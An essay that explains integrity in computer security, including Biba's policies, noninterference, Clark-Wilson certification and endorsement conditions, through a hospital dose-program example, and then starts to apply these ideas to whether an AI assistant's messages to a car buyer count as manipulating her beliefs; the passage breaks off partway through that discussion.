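# Integrity and endorsement in computer security as a model for not manipulating human beliefs

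## Trusted state and untrusted input in computer security

In computer security, trusted data has integrity if only trusted sources have influenced it. The field has exact definitions of integrity, and the question is whether they also apply to a speaker and a listener. Can anything protect a person's beliefs from a manipulative speaker, in particular an AI system, the way a computer protects trusted data from untrusted input? Any answer must account for the fact that every message a listener understands changes some belief. It also depends on what the computer's protection actually does, which is less than the word "protection" suggests.

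A hospital program that calculates drug doses might keep the patient's weight and the dose in storage that only vetted staff and software may write to. It might also fetch text from the web, which anyone could have written. Security engineers call the weight and the dose high-integrity, or trusted, and the web text low-integrity, or untrusted. They want to prevent whoever wrote the web text from influencing the dose.

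### Integrity labels

Ken Biba wrote the founding report on the subject in 1975 at MITRE, a research corporation working for the US Air Force. The revised edition is *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Military computer security had until then mostly meant secrecy, but Biba was worried about sabotage. He gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs consult it, and logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency. Everyone should therefore be able to read it, and hardly anyone should be able to change it. No single secrecy level achieves both, so Biba gave every item a second, separate label.

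The label on data reflects how much harm sabotaging it would do. The label on a running program reflects how far its user deserves trust, but is no higher than the program's task requires. Biba borrowed the names Confidential, Secret and Top Secret for the ranks, and added compartments such as logistics or budget control, so two labels can be incomparable, with neither above the other.

A label can also be a set of people instead of a rank, as in some schemes that Li, Mao and Zdancewic describe in *Information Integrity Policies*. In one scheme, the label {Alice, Bob} means that Alice and Bob may both have altered the data, so adding names makes the data less trustworthy. In another, the same label means that Alice and Bob both trust the data, so adding names makes the data more trustworthy.

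Biba took his notion of integrity from ordinary speech, where a person of integrity is someone who behaves consistently by some standard, whether or not the standard is good. Likewise, a computer system has integrity if it can be relied on to follow a well-defined code of behaviour, whatever the code. An outside authority must first judge that the system behaves properly, and integrity rules then keep others from corrupting it.

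Corruption can be direct or indirect. Biba compared the two to attacking a person with a knife and poisoning their food. In the dose program, corruption is direct when an outsider's program overwrites the dose field, and indirect when the dose program itself fetches, reads and acts on a malicious web page.

### Biba's three policies

Biba's report contains three main policies, which differ in how they handle a program reading data of lower integrity than its own. The notation $i(x)$ means the integrity level of $x$, where $x$ is a program or a piece of data.

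Under strict integrity, a program $s$ may read data $o$ only if $i(s) \le i(o)$, and may write to $o$ only if $i(o) \le i(s)$. These rules are called "no read down" and "no write up", and a third rule stops a program from starting another program of higher integrity. The dose program therefore may not open the web page at all. Biba proved that the rules also stop information from reaching a higher integrity level indirectly. Suppose program $s_1$ reads $o_1$ and writes $o_2$, program $s_2$ reads $o_2$ and writes $o_3$, and so on. The read and write rules give $i(o_{k+1}) \le i(s_k) \le i(o_k)$ at every step, so the last item in the chain can never have a higher level than the first.

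The low-water mark policy drops the ban on reading and makes the reader pay for it. When a program reads something, its own level falls to the lower of the two:

$$i_{\text{new}}(s) = \min\big(i(s),\, i(o)\big)$$

The dose program may open the web page, but after that it can no longer write the dose. The guarantee about chains still holds. Biba found the policy unpleasant in practice because a program that reads less trusted data can lose the ability to do its own work, and only restarting it restores that ability. He also considered a variant in which the level of the data falls whenever a less trusted program writes to it. This variant allows bad modifications, and the lowered label only shows that they happened.

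The ring policy keeps "no write up" but lets any program read anything. The dose program may read the web page and then write the dose, and the system relies on the program to check what it has read. This is the most convenient of the three policies, but the system itself does not protect against poisoned input.

*Integrity*, Purdue University's lecture notes on Biba's work, sorts the policies by how much each assumes about the programs it governs, which is probably the most useful way to remember them.

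| Policy | May the dose program read the web page? | May it write the dose afterwards? | Assumption about the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | No | The case does not arise | Bad input can contaminate it |
| Low-water mark | Yes | No | Bad input can contaminate it, but it adds no bad data of its own |
| Ring | Yes | Yes | It processes any input correctly |

Biba recommended strict integrity because it gave the most protection that seemed practicable and was easy to understand. He reserved the ring policy for places that would find strict integrity too cumbersome. Young, in *Modeling Integrity*, reports that only strict integrity had much continuing influence, and it is what people now mean by "the Biba model". Deployed systems have often been looser. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Multilevel Security* gives the example of Windows Vista, which ran Internet Explorer at a Low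 integrity level so that an attacker who took over the browser still could not change system files. This protection depends on limits on writing, the half of the strict integrity rules that the ring policy keeps.

### The mirror image of secrecy

Strict integrity inverts an older policy for secrecy. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula formulated the standard military version in 1973, under which a program may not read data above its own secrecy level ("no read up") or write data below it ("no write down"). Anderson's chapter treats the second rule as the real innovation. This rule guards against the Trojan horse, an innocent-looking program that, when an officer with clearance runs it, copies secret files to a place where its author can read them.

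| | Secrecy (Bell-LaPadula) | Integrity (Biba's strict policy) |
|---|---|---|
| A program may read | its own level and below | its own level and above |
| A program may write | its own level and above | its own level and below |
| Information drifts towards | greater secrecy | lower trust |

Modern notation orders secrecy and integrity labels in the same way. *Formalization of security* (Barthe, 2026) orders the secrecy labels as Public ≤ Secret and the integrity labels as Trusted ≤ Untrusted, and information may only move up each order. Trusted data sits at the bottom, like public data, because public data can go anywhere without violating secrecy and trusted data can go anywhere without violating integrity. Some papers that use this order, such as *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021), call untrusted data "high", whereas "high-integrity data" usually means trusted data.

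Integrity rules mirror secrecy rules only imperfectly. According to the Purdue notes, a program cannot leak a secret it has never read, but it can produce bad data without reading anything. Secrecy rules can therefore hold even if ordinary programs are malicious, while integrity rules always require some trust in the programs that write the trusted data.

### Noninterference: two runs that differ in one place

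Biba's rules apply to each attempt to read or write separately, so they can forbid harmless ones. Suppose the dose program opens the web page only to show it in a side window. The hospital cares about whether the page affects the dose, and here it doesn't, but strict integrity still forbids the program from opening it.

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, supplied a definition in terms of effects, which they called noninterference. They pictured a machine that receives commands from several groups of users. One group does not interfere with another if what the first group does has no effect on what the second group sees. To make this exact, take any sequence of commands $w$, and let $\text{purge}(w)$ be the same sequence with all the first group's commands deleted. Then the requirement, for every $w$ and for every user in the second group, is

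$$\text{out}(w) = \text{out}(\text{purge}(w))$$

where $\text{out}$ is what that user sees at the end. Most of their paper concerns secrecy, but their first example fits integrity just as well: if the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file do not interfere with a user, then nobody can use those commands to change what the user reads in that file.

Later writers usually compare two full runs instead of deleting commands. For a machine without randomness the two versions agree. Two sequences that differ only in the untrusted group's commands become identical after the deletion, so they must produce the same output; and the purged sequence is itself one that differs from the original only in those commands. Li and colleagues state the two-run version for a program $f$ that takes an untrusted input $a$ and a trusted input $b$, and returns an untrusted output $c$ and a trusted output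 $d$. The program is noninterfering if, for all $a$, $a'$ and $b$,

$$f(a, b) = (c, d) \;\Rightarrow\; f(a', b) = (c', d)$$

This means that if a program runs twice with the same trusted input and any two untrusted inputs, its trusted output must be the same both times. The untrusted output may change from $c$ to $c'$. Researchers still use this definition. *Wanilla* (2025), an analysis method for WebAssembly (a low-level code format that web browsers run), describes integrity as an attacker's inability to alter a system's trusted state by modifying its untrusted inputs.

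Here is the dose program in three versions. The patient weighs 70 kg, and the two web texts for the test are "Drink water" and "Double every dose".

```
dose = 5 * weight_kg
side_window = web_text
```

The dose is 350 mg with either text. The side window differs between the runs, which is allowed because the window is untrusted. No web text could change the dose, so this version is noninterfering.

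```
dose = 5 * weight_kg + len(web_text)
```

The first text has 11 characters and the second has 17, so the dose is 361 mg in one run and 367 mg in the other. This is an explicit flow: the program computes the trusted value directly from the untrusted one. (It doesn't matter that the text's length is a silly thing to add to a dose. Any dependence counts.)

```
dose = 5 * weight_kg
if "Double" in web_text:
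    dose = 10 * weight_kg
```

Now the dose is 350 mg with the first text and 700 mg with the second, even though both assignments have only trusted data on the right-hand side. The web text affects the dose by determining which assignment runs. Specialists call this an implicit flow.

A guard that watches a program as it runs can miss implicit flows. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) works through the same pattern with a secret in place of the web text. Suppose the guard raises an alarm when the dose changes inside a branch that untrusted data selected. If the page contains "Double every dose", the alarm goes off. If it contains "Drink water", the program skips the branch and nothing writes to the dose, so the guard raises no alarm. But the dose is still 350 mg partly because whoever wrote the page chose to leave out the instruction to double it.

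A run-time guard can patch this by treating everything after the branch as tainted, whichever way the branch went. Labels can then only become less trusted as the program runs, and Sabelfeld and Myers report that this "label creep" makes such systems too restrictive for general use. Biba had much the same trouble with the low-water mark. Alternatively, a compiler can analyse the program's text before it runs, mark the inside of the branch as depending on untrusted data, and reject any assignment there to a trusted variable. Li and colleagues show the compiler for Jif, a variant of Java with such labels, rejecting a program of this form. Such a compiler raises some false alarms, since it would also reject a program whose two branches happened to set the same dose.

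### Why a single run cannot settle it

The guard failed with "Drink water" for a general reason. Noninterference is a relation between runs, so one run does not contain enough information to decide whether a program satisfies it. Three programs, again for the 70 kg patient, illustrate this.

| Program | Dose with "Drink water" | Dose with "Double every dose" | Noninterfering on these texts? |
|---|---|---|---|
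| Always 5 mg per kg | 350 | 350 | Yes |
| Always 10 mg per kg | 700 | 700 | Yes |
| Follows the web page | 350 | 700 | No |

If the record of a run contains only the inputs and the final dose, each run of the third program is also a run of one of the other two. Its runs that give 350 match runs of the first program, and its runs that give 700 match runs of the second. Any test that judges runs one at a time and accepts every run of the two good programs must therefore accept every run of the bad one too.

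Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, built a general theory on this observation. They distinguish properties of individual runs, which a system has if each of its runs satisfies them on its own, from properties of the whole set of runs, which they call hyperproperties. "The system may not write to the network after reading from a file" is of the first kind, because a violation can be found in the record of one run. So is ordinary access control, including rules like Biba's. Noninterference is of the second kind, and so was every other information-flow policy they examined. They did not claim this for all possible information-flow policies, because the term has no agreed definition.

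One pair of runs with different doses proves that the web text interferes. A thousand pairs with matching doses prove very little, because the program may react to a phrase that nobody tried. Proving that the text never interferes requires reasoning about all possible texts, usually from the program's code.

Randomness makes the comparison harder. Clarkson and Schneider give an example about secrets that also applies to integrity. Suppose a program sets the dose to 350, to 700, or to whichever of those two numbers the web page names, and how it chooses among these options is unspecified. The possible doses are 350 and 700 whatever the page contains, so a test that compares sets of possible outcomes finds no influence. If a programmer then makes the program always use the page's number, it still does only what the original could have done, but the page controls the dose completely. The page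 influences the dose even in the original version if the program picks each option with equal probability, because the number on the page then comes up two times in three. A test that compares probabilities detects this. Sabelfeld and Myers classify such shifts in probability as covert channels, which are routes by which information travels through something not meant to carry it.

Their list also includes a program's failure to finish. A web text that sends the dose program into an endless loop leaves the patient with no dose, and the formula above doesn't cover this case because it compares only completed runs. Whether a program satisfies integrity also depends on what the attacker can do. *Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic* (2023) contains a tiny program that makes sure an untrusted variable holds 0 and then copies it into a trusted variable. The program satisfies integrity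 against the attacker the paper mainly considers, but not against a more powerful one. A claim of noninterference therefore depends on which inputs the attacker may vary, when the attacker may vary them, and which outputs have to stay fixed.

### Wrong values that pass and good advice that fails

Noninterference does not guarantee that the dose is right. If the first program's line were `dose = 50 * weight_kg`, a slip of one decimal place, the patient would get 3,500 mg. The program would still be noninterfering, because the web text would have no effect on the result. Sabelfeld and Myers note that a system can damage integrity, unlike secrecy, without any outside contact, just by computing incorrectly, and that a strong guarantee would need a proof that the program is correct. Li and colleagues conclude that noninterference gives a weaker notion of integrity than practice needs. That is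 a fair complaint if integrity includes accuracy, as it does in the textbook definition they quote. Biba's own definition does not guarantee accuracy, since it leaves the quality of the standard to somebody else.

The test also does not distinguish helpful untrusted input from harmful input. Suppose the web text is a genuine notice from the drug's manufacturer, warning that the published figure of 5 mg per kg is twice what it should be. A program that halves the dose because of the notice violates noninterference, while one that ignores the notice and overdoses the patient satisfies it. The formula requires only that the trusted output be the same for every pair of untrusted inputs, so the truth of the text and the intentions of its author have no effect on the result.

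Li and colleagues call full noninterference usually too restrictive in practice, because any program that acts on information from the network violates it. They describe the standard remedy, endorsement, which is a deliberate exception that lets a program treat a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted, for instance after checking its digital signature.

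## How untrusted data is allowed to become trusted

A login page cannot work without endorsement. The password guess is untrusted because anyone could have typed it, but the decision to open the account has to be trusted. Noninterference requires that decision to be the same for every guess, so for any given stored password, the checker would have to accept all guesses or none.

The checker also breaks the secrecy version of the rule. Its answer depends on the stored password, so even "wrong password" reveals one string that the password isn't. The program therefore needs two deliberate exceptions. Declassification makes secret information less secret, which lets the guesser learn an answer computed from the password. Endorsement is the counterpart for integrity. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, define it as treating information as more trustworthy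 than the information that has influenced it. The checker does this when it treats a stranger's guess as trustworthy enough to help determine who gets in.

Specialists call both exceptions "downgrading", even though one of them raises trust in the information. The term fits because both move information down an order that puts Public below Secret and Trusted below Untrusted.

Endorsement changes the label on data without checking the data. In the small programming languages that researchers use to study it, `endorse(guess)` returns the string unchanged, with a new label, and adds an entry to the record of the run. A programmer who wants the string checked first has to write that check.

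### Clark and Wilson's certified procedures

David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney treated this check as a separate job. In a 1987 paper comparing military and commercial security policies, they argued that businesses worry mostly about fraud and error, and that accountants already had methods against both. Four organisations sponsored a three-day workshop in response that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

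Clark and Wilson took two practices from bookkeeping. Staff change the books only through set transactions that keep the accounts balanced, so money leaving one account has to appear in another. Firms also split jobs so that nobody can complete a fraud alone. For example, the person who orders the goods does not also approve the payment.

The Clark-Wilson model calls trusted data, such as account balances, "constrained data items". All other data, including whatever a user types, are "unconstrained data items". Only "transformation procedures" may change constrained items, and the system keeps a list of which users may run which procedures on which items. A person must certify that each procedure keeps valid data valid, and whoever certifies a procedure may not run it.

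Clark and Wilson also have a rule for untrusted input. For every possible value of an unconstrained item, the procedure that accepts it must either convert it into a valid constrained item or reject it. If a warehouse clerk types a quantity for an order, the procedure may turn "12" into an order line, but it must reject "-12" or a string of ten thousand letters without changing the stock records. Biba's ring policy also relied on programs to check what they read. Clark and Wilson add a named person who examines the program and is responsible for it.

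The certifier has to know the warehouse's business to know what makes an order valid. The rule also does not specify how much influence the clerk keeps. Both 12 and 13 are valid quantities, and what the clerk types determines which one enters the trusted records. To describe that remaining influence exactly, researchers went back to comparing runs.

### What is left of noninterference

Cecchetti and colleagues prove a theorem that they call noninterference modulo downgrading. Take a program that obeys the rules of their language, run it twice with different untrusted inputs, and write $t_1$ and $t_2$ for the records of the two runs. Then

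$$t_1 \approx t_2 \quad \text{or} \quad t_1 \text{ or } t_2 \text{ contains an endorsement of untrusted data}$$

where $\approx$ means that the trusted entries in the two records match. In words, the two runs either look alike to anyone who sees only the trusted data, or there is an exception event to account for the difference. The records include intermediate values as well as the final output, so an influence counts even if the program later throws the affected value away. The theorem covers secrecy too, with declassifications in place of endorsements.

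A program without any endorsements must therefore satisfy the original noninterference test. To find out how a web page could have affected a patient's dose, an auditor can start from the lines that contain the word `endorse`, which may be a handful in a program of a million lines.

The theorem doesn't limit what happens at those lines, though. Consider this version of the hospital's dose program:

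```
safe_text = endorse(web_text)
dose = first_number_in(safe_text)
```

Whoever wrote the web page now fully controls the dose. The theorem still holds, because whenever two pages lead to different doses, the record contains an endorsement, which the theorem allows as an exception. This exception is a terrible one, and most later work in the field consists of conditions that rule out particular kinds of bad exception.

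### Exceptions that an attacker can steer

Researchers worked out these conditions for secrecy first. Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, give the example of a service that holds an old figure and a new one, and must not release the new one before a certain time:

```
if request_time >= embargo_time:
    return declassify(new_data)
else:
    return old_data
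```

The release is intended. The problem is that the requester supplies the request time. Suppose the embargo ends on day 10, today is day 3, and the new figure is either 5 or 7.

| Time the requester claims | Reply if the new figure is 5 | Reply if the new figure is 7 | Can the requester tell 5 from 7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 9 | old figure | old figure | No |
| Day 11 | 5 | 7 | Yes |

The requester gets the secret by lying about the date. Robust declassification, which Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers introduced in 2001, forbids this by requiring that the attacker have no influence on what the program releases. If one attack fails to reveal a secret, no other attack may reveal it. The embargo program fails this test because the two rows of the table end differently. If the program read the date from a trusted clock instead, it would reply with the old figure on day 3 whatever the requester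 entered.

Showing that a program violates noninterference takes two runs with different secrets, since a change in the reply reveals that information was released. Showing that it violates robust declassification takes four, because one must also vary the attack to see that the attacker affected the release.

Some harmless programs fail this comparison. Cecchetti and colleagues describe a program that uses a secret bit to choose which of two attacker-supplied messages to publish. An attacker who supplies two different messages learns the bit, but one who supplies the same message twice learns nothing. The program offers every attacker the same release, so the results differ only because the second attacker chose messages poorly. They call attacks like the second inept and exclude them from the comparison.

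Some harmful programs pass because they do not always finish. Askarov and Myers object that the earlier definitions dealt only with runs that finish, so a program that never finishes counted as robust whatever it released along the way. This gap included web servers, which are meant to run indefinitely. *Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic* gives an example of a program that publishes the secret if the attacker's input is 1 and otherwise loops forever. It passes a standard definition that compares four runs with two different attacks, because at least one of the attacks makes the program loop forever. Askarov and Myers close much of this gap by tracking what the attacker knows after each visible event, instead of comparing the outputs of finished runs.

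### Letting the attacker choose some things

Robust declassification is sometimes too strict. In the embargo example, Askarov and Myers also consider a policy that lets requesters name any past time. A server can enforce this policy if it checks the claimed time against its own clock, endorses it if it passes, and then decides what to release. The requester's choice of time now affects the release, which the designer accepts. A usable condition has to permit this influence without permitting every other kind.

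Myers, Andrei Sabelfeld and Zdancewic proposed one such condition, qualified robustness, in the mid-2000s. It treats an endorsed value as if it could be anything, so in the formal model `endorse(request_time)` may return any time, whatever the requester sent. The set of possible replies is therefore the same for every request, and the requester's choice of time does not make the program fail the condition. If an input that the program never endorsed also affected the release, the sets would differ and the program would fail.

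The condition compares sets of possible outcomes, so it can miss an attacker's control, as such comparisons did when a web page could name the dose. Askarov and Myers raise this objection. They also call the arbitrary return value "somewhat ad-hoc" and say it imitates what an attacker can do without directly describing how much control the attacker has.

In their own version, an endorsement returns the real value and records it. The comparison then leaves out any attack that led the program to endorse a different value. The condition at each release of information is

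$$R^{\triangleright}_{\text{before}} \setminus \Phi \;\subseteq\; R_{\text{after}}$$

Here $R^{\triangleright}_{\text{before}}$ is the set of attacks that match the actual attack's effect on the attacker's knowledge up to the release, and that go on to release something or to finish. $R_{\text{after}}$ is the set of attacks that still match after the release. $\Phi$ is the set of attacks that the program has already distinguished from the actual one by endorsing a different value. So every attack that matched before the release must still match after it, unless it is in $\Phi$.

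It matters a great deal exactly what the program endorses. Adapting one of their examples, suppose a seller has secret minimum prices of 7 and 3 for two items, and a stranger submits a single offer:

```
answer_1 = endorse(offer < minimum_1)
answer_2 = offer < minimum_2
```

Offers of 1 and 5 are both below 7, so the program endorses the same answer for both. But 1 is below 3 and 5 isn't, so the second answers differ. The program fails because the stranger's choice of offer affects what he learns about the second price, and the program endorsed only the answer about the first item. If it endorses the offer itself, it passes, because the remaining attacks all make the same offer and get the same answers. The stranger learns as much about the second price as before, and the only change is that the designer has accepted his choice of offer.

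Another of their examples is more troublesome, because its shape is so common:

```
if offer > 0:
    limit = endorse(offer)
answer = limit < minimum
```

Suppose the limit and the minimum both start at 7. If the stranger offers 1, the program endorses the offer, the limit becomes 1, and the answer is yes. If the stranger offers 0, the program skips the endorsement, and the answer is no because 7 is not less than 7. The record of the second run contains no endorsement to explain the different answer. The stranger has determined whether the endorsement happens, so the program fails.

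In almost every sensible use of endorsement, the program examines an untrusted value and endorses it only if it passes a test, so the untrusted value affects whether the endorsement happens. The Jif language therefore gained a construct called checked endorsement, which combines the test and the endorsement in one operation. Askarov and Myers later gave the first exact definition of what it guarantees and showed how to translate checked endorsements into plain ones.

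The dose program shows the idea. Suppose the hospital wants to use the dose rate on the web page, in mg per kg, provided it lies between 2 and 5:

```
in_range = endorse(2 <= web_rate <= 5)
if in_range:
    rate = endorse(web_rate)
else:
    rate = 5
dose = rate * weight_kg
```

The program first endorses the yes-or-no result of the test so that it can branch on a trusted value. It endorses the rate itself only on the branch where the test succeeded. For the 70 kg patient, pages that give rates of 10 and 50 both lead to 350 mg, because both rates fail the test and a failed rate has no effect beyond the fact that it failed. Rates of 2 and 4 pass, so the program endorses them and allows them to produce different doses, 140 mg and 280 mg.

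So the guarantee is that the page's author can choose any dose from 140 mg to 350 mg but none outside that range. How well this protects the patient depends entirely on the test. If the right rate is 2.5, a forger can double the dose by writing 5 on the page, even when the program works as designed.

### Endorsing only what the provider could read

Cecchetti and colleagues found a different fault, which concerns what the provider of the data knows. Here is a password checker that satisfied the rules of earlier languages:

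```
def check_password(guess):
    trusted_guess = endorse(guess)
    result = (trusted_guess == password)
    return declassify(result)
```

Because the programmer has labelled the guess as secret, other code in the program, faulty or malicious, can call `check_password(password)`. The compiler accepts the call because it passes a secret value to a parameter labelled secret. The function compares the password with itself and reports a match, so an attacker who has never seen the password gets in. Robust declassification doesn't prevent this, because the program endorsed the guess before the guess affected the release.

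The fault is in the endorsement. A designer accepts a stranger's guess because the stranger had to come up with it, and so a correct guess is good evidence that the stranger knows the password. That reasoning collapses if the stranger can submit something he is unable to read. Cecchetti and colleagues therefore require endorsement to be transparent, which means that a program may endorse information only if its provider could have read it. In the repaired checker, the guess carries a label that lets the guesser read it. The compiler then refuses to let the stored password flow into it. (A lucky guess still works, of course.)

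Their auction example has the same fault with two honest-looking bidders. Alice and Bob send sealed bids to an auctioneer whom they both trust. The protocol goes like this:

1. Alice submits her bid, with a label under which it can come out only if both she and Bob agree.
2. The auctioneer endorses her bid, so that she can't change it alone, and sends it to both of them in protected form.
3. Bob submits a bid with the same kind of secrecy label.
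4. The auctioneer endorses Bob's bid, then declassifies both bids and announces the winner.

In step 3, Bob can submit "Alice's bid plus one", computed on the protected value, without ever reading her bid. If Alice bids 100, Bob's bid is 101, so he always wins at the lowest price that could have won. The release in step 4 satisfies robust declassification because both bids are trusted by then. The mistake comes just before the release, when the auctioneer endorses a number that may depend on a secret Bob couldn't see.

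Adding one to a number without being able to read it may sound like a trick of the labels, but some cryptographic schemes really allow it. In a commitment scheme, a bidder sends a sealed version of a value and opens it later. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* lists three requirements for such schemes: the receiver cannot open anything the sender did not commit to, the receiver learns nothing secret before the sender reveals it, and the sender cannot change the value afterwards. One well-known scheme, Pedersen's, seals a bid $m$ as $g^m h^r$ in modular arithmetic, where $g$ and $h$ are public and $r$ is a random number that Alice keeps to herself. Bob multiplies the sealed bid by $g$:

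$$g \cdot g^m h^r = g^{m+1} h^r$$

This is a valid seal on $m+1$. Bob can't open it yet, but when Alice publishes $m$ and $r$ to open hers, he publishes $m+1$ and $r$ to open his. He has broken none of the three requirements. Cryptographers call schemes with this weakness malleable, and *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* takes its title from this term.

Cecchetti and colleagues repair the auction by labeling Alice's bid as readable only by Alice, and Bob's bid as readable by Bob. Anything Bob computes from Alice's bid then carries the same restriction as her bid, so he can't submit it under his own label. The auctioneer can safely endorse both bids because each bidder must have been able to read the bid they sent.

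Transparent endorsement requires that secrets have no meaningful influence on whether a program endorses an attacker's value or on which value it endorses. It mirrors robust declassification, which requires that untrusted input have no meaningful influence on the release of secrets. The proof of robust declassification works only for programs without endorsements, because an endorsed value is free to affect later releases, and the proof of transparent endorsement works only for programs without declassifications. The password checker has one of each, so neither proof covers it. The combined condition, nonmalleable information flow, compares runs only for as long as their earlier endorsements and releases are the same. If two attacks lead the program to endorse the same value, they must affect later releases in the same way. Likewise, if two secrets lead to the same releases, they must affect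 later endorsements in the same way. Askarov and Myers used a similar device when they excluded attacks with different endorsed values.

### Problems and excuses

The modal-logic paper of 2023 is easier going. Modal logic is the logic of words like "can", "may" and "eventually", and the paper puts every one of these conditions in the form "potential problem ⇒ excuse". Integrity, for an agent $A$, becomes

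$$\langle W_A^C \rangle \Diamond \varphi \;\Rightarrow\; \Diamond \langle W_A^P \rangle \varphi$$

The symbol $\Diamond$ means "eventually", $\langle W_A^C \rangle$ means "by some change that $A$ is capable of making", and $\langle W_A^P \rangle$ means "by some change that $A$ is permitted to make". Integrity is violated if $A$ can do something now that eventually makes $\varphi$ true, unless $A$ will eventually be permitted to bring $\varphi$ about directly. For example, if a hacker can make the dose 700 mg, that violates integrity unless the hacker was allowed to set the dose to 700 mg. Endorsement means adding to the list of what $A$ is permitted to change.

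Robust declassification also has a short definition in this style. Any secrecy violation that an attacker can cause must already exist when the attacker does nothing. For transparent endorsement, the paper gives three one-line programs, in which $u$ is untrusted, $s$ is secret, and $t$, $t_1$ and $t_2$ are trusted.

| Program | Transparent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `t := u` | Yes | The secret has no effect on the endorsement |
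| `if s = 1 then t := u` | No | The secret determines whether $u$ affects trusted data |
| `if s = 1 then t1 := u else t2 := u` | Yes | $u$ affects trusted data either way |

Accepting the last program may seem too permissive, and the paper itself raises doubts about it. Suppose a later piece of code copies $t_1$ into a variable with a higher level of trust. That step may also be acceptable when examined alone. But when the two run in sequence, the secret determines whether the untrusted value reaches the higher level, which transparent endorsement should prevent. Two pieces of code that each satisfy the condition can therefore combine into one that doesn't. This is a problem for certifying procedures one at a time, as Clark and Wilson proposed.

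### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and David Sands sorted the many proposals for declassification by four questions, which carry over to endorsement fairly well. In the dose program they look like this:

| Question | For declassification | For endorsing the web page |
|---|---|---|
| What? | Which information may get out? | Which part of the page may affect the dose: only the rate, or all of it? |
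| Who? | Who controls the release? | Who can affect whether the program endorses the page: only hospital staff, or also its author? |
| Where? | At which points in the system? | In which lines of code: only the checking routine, or anywhere? |
| When? | After which event or date? | Only after the program has checked the manufacturer's signature? |

Sabelfeld and Sands didn't explicitly consider endorsement. They placed robust declassification under "who", and Cecchetti and colleagues think transparent endorsement and nonmalleable information flow probably belong there too, since all three are about influence on the exception. "Who" can also include influence from outside the program. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* points out that malicious users may try to mislead the administrator who updates a system's policy, and that most formal models give administrators little help in determining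 how attackers may have influenced an update.

The modal-logic paper addresses "when" by making the order of operations matter. In its notation, a program that endorses $A$'s influence on $t$ and then copies $u$ into $t$ satisfies integrity, but one that copies first and endorses afterwards does not. On "what", the paper shows a difference between secrecy and integrity. A designer can declassify one precise fact, such as whether two secret bits are equal, without revealing either bit. The authors find no straightforward way to endorse influence over a single fact like that. They can give an agent permission to influence a particular variable, which is much coarser.

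None of these conditions requires the endorsed data to be good. The program `t := u`, which copies untrusted data straight into trusted storage, satisfies transparent endorsement. A program that always publishes its only secret satisfies robust declassification, since no attacker can affect whether the secret comes out. The theory constrains how a program makes exceptions, but the designer has to supply the endorsement rule, the condition that an influence must meet to count as endorsed, and the theory doesn't ensure that this rule is a good one. The rule for a password checker is easy to write because the program only has to compare the input with a right answer already in storage. The dose program has no right answer to compare with, so somebody who knows the drug has to choose the 2 and the 5.

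## What it means to treat beliefs as trusted state

In the dose program, a web page has to pass a check before it can change the dose. People often let text change their minds without any check. On 25 August 2000, the press-release service Internet Wire received a forged e-mail announcing that the chief executive of Emulex, a server and storage company, had resigned and that the company would restate its earnings. Internet Wire published the news without verifying it, other services passed it on, and Emulex's share price fell from $113 to $43 before anyone exposed the hoax.

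The security writer Bruce Schneier (2000) called this a semantic attack, an attack on the way people assign meaning to content. He distinguished it from physical attacks on machines and wires and from syntactic attacks on the logic of software, a division he credited to Martin Libicki's writing on the future of warfare. He warned that "digital signatures", "authentication" and "integrity" would not be enough. That seems right, because later readers received a genuine Internet Wire release, and a real chief executive can sign a false statement. A signature check would probably have caught this particular forgery, though.

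In their 2004 book chapter *Cognitive Hacking*, Cybenko, Giani and Thompson defined the term as an attack on a computer or information system that succeeds only by changing users' perceptions and their resulting behaviour. In *Cognitive Hacking and the Value of Information*, they contrast it with autonomous attacks, which operate entirely within computers and networks. These definitions identify people's beliefs as a target, but to define integrity for beliefs, one also has to specify what the trusted state is and what must not affect it.

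### A listener as a program

Suppose Nora is thinking of buying a used car and asks an AI assistant about it. Write $P_t(A)$ for the probability she gives to a statement $A$ at time $t$. Before the conversation she thinks it 20% likely that the car has been in a crash, so $P_t(\text{crash}) = 0.2$. Her beliefs then change by some procedure $U$:

$$P_{t+1} = U(P_t, e, m)$$

Here $e$ is what she sees for herself, such as the state of the paintwork, and $m$ is what the assistant tells her. Her existing beliefs and her own observations are the trusted inputs, the message is the untrusted input, and her new beliefs are the trusted output. Noninterference then requires, for every pair of messages $m$ and $m'$,

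$$U(P_t, e, m) = U(P_t, e, m')$$

So whatever the assistant tells her, Nora must end up believing the same things. The argument that this rules out all communication has four premises:

1. The listener's beliefs are trusted state.
2. The speaker is not trusted to change them, so the speaker's messages are untrusted input.
3. Trusted state has integrity only if it would have been the same whatever the untrusted input.
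4. A listener who understands a sentence acquires at least one belief that she would not have had if the speaker had said something else.

It follows that every sentence Nora understands violates the integrity of her beliefs.

The fourth premise holds even when people hear things they already know. If the assistant tells Nora that cars have wheels, she now believes that the assistant said so, and perhaps that it thinks she is foolish. One could leave beliefs about the conversation out of the trusted state. The remark about wheels would then no longer violate integrity, but anything she could use in deciding whether to buy the car still would.

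This conclusion is unacceptable as a definition of manipulation, because it counts a warning about faulty brakes as manipulation along with a swindle. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who wants to keep the security model has to change one of the first three premises. Endorsement changes the third by permitting some influences, but we should first check whether something simpler would work.

### Silence also changes beliefs

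An assistant might try to leave Nora's beliefs alone by saying nothing. Suppose it has searched the accident records, and she knows that it would find and report a real crash nine times in ten and would never invent one. If it doesn't mention a crash, Bayes' rule gives

$$P_{t+1}(\text{crash}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 1} \approx 0.024$$

| What happens | Nora's probability of a crash |
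|---|---|
| She never consults the assistant | 20% |
| The assistant reports a crash | 100% |
| The assistant does not mention a crash | about 2.4% |

The assistant's silence has cut Nora's probability of a crash to about an eighth of what it was. A less reflective Nora might infer nothing from the silence and stay at 20%, but she would have reached 100% if the assistant had reported the crash. Either way, the assistant has affected what she believes by withholding the report.

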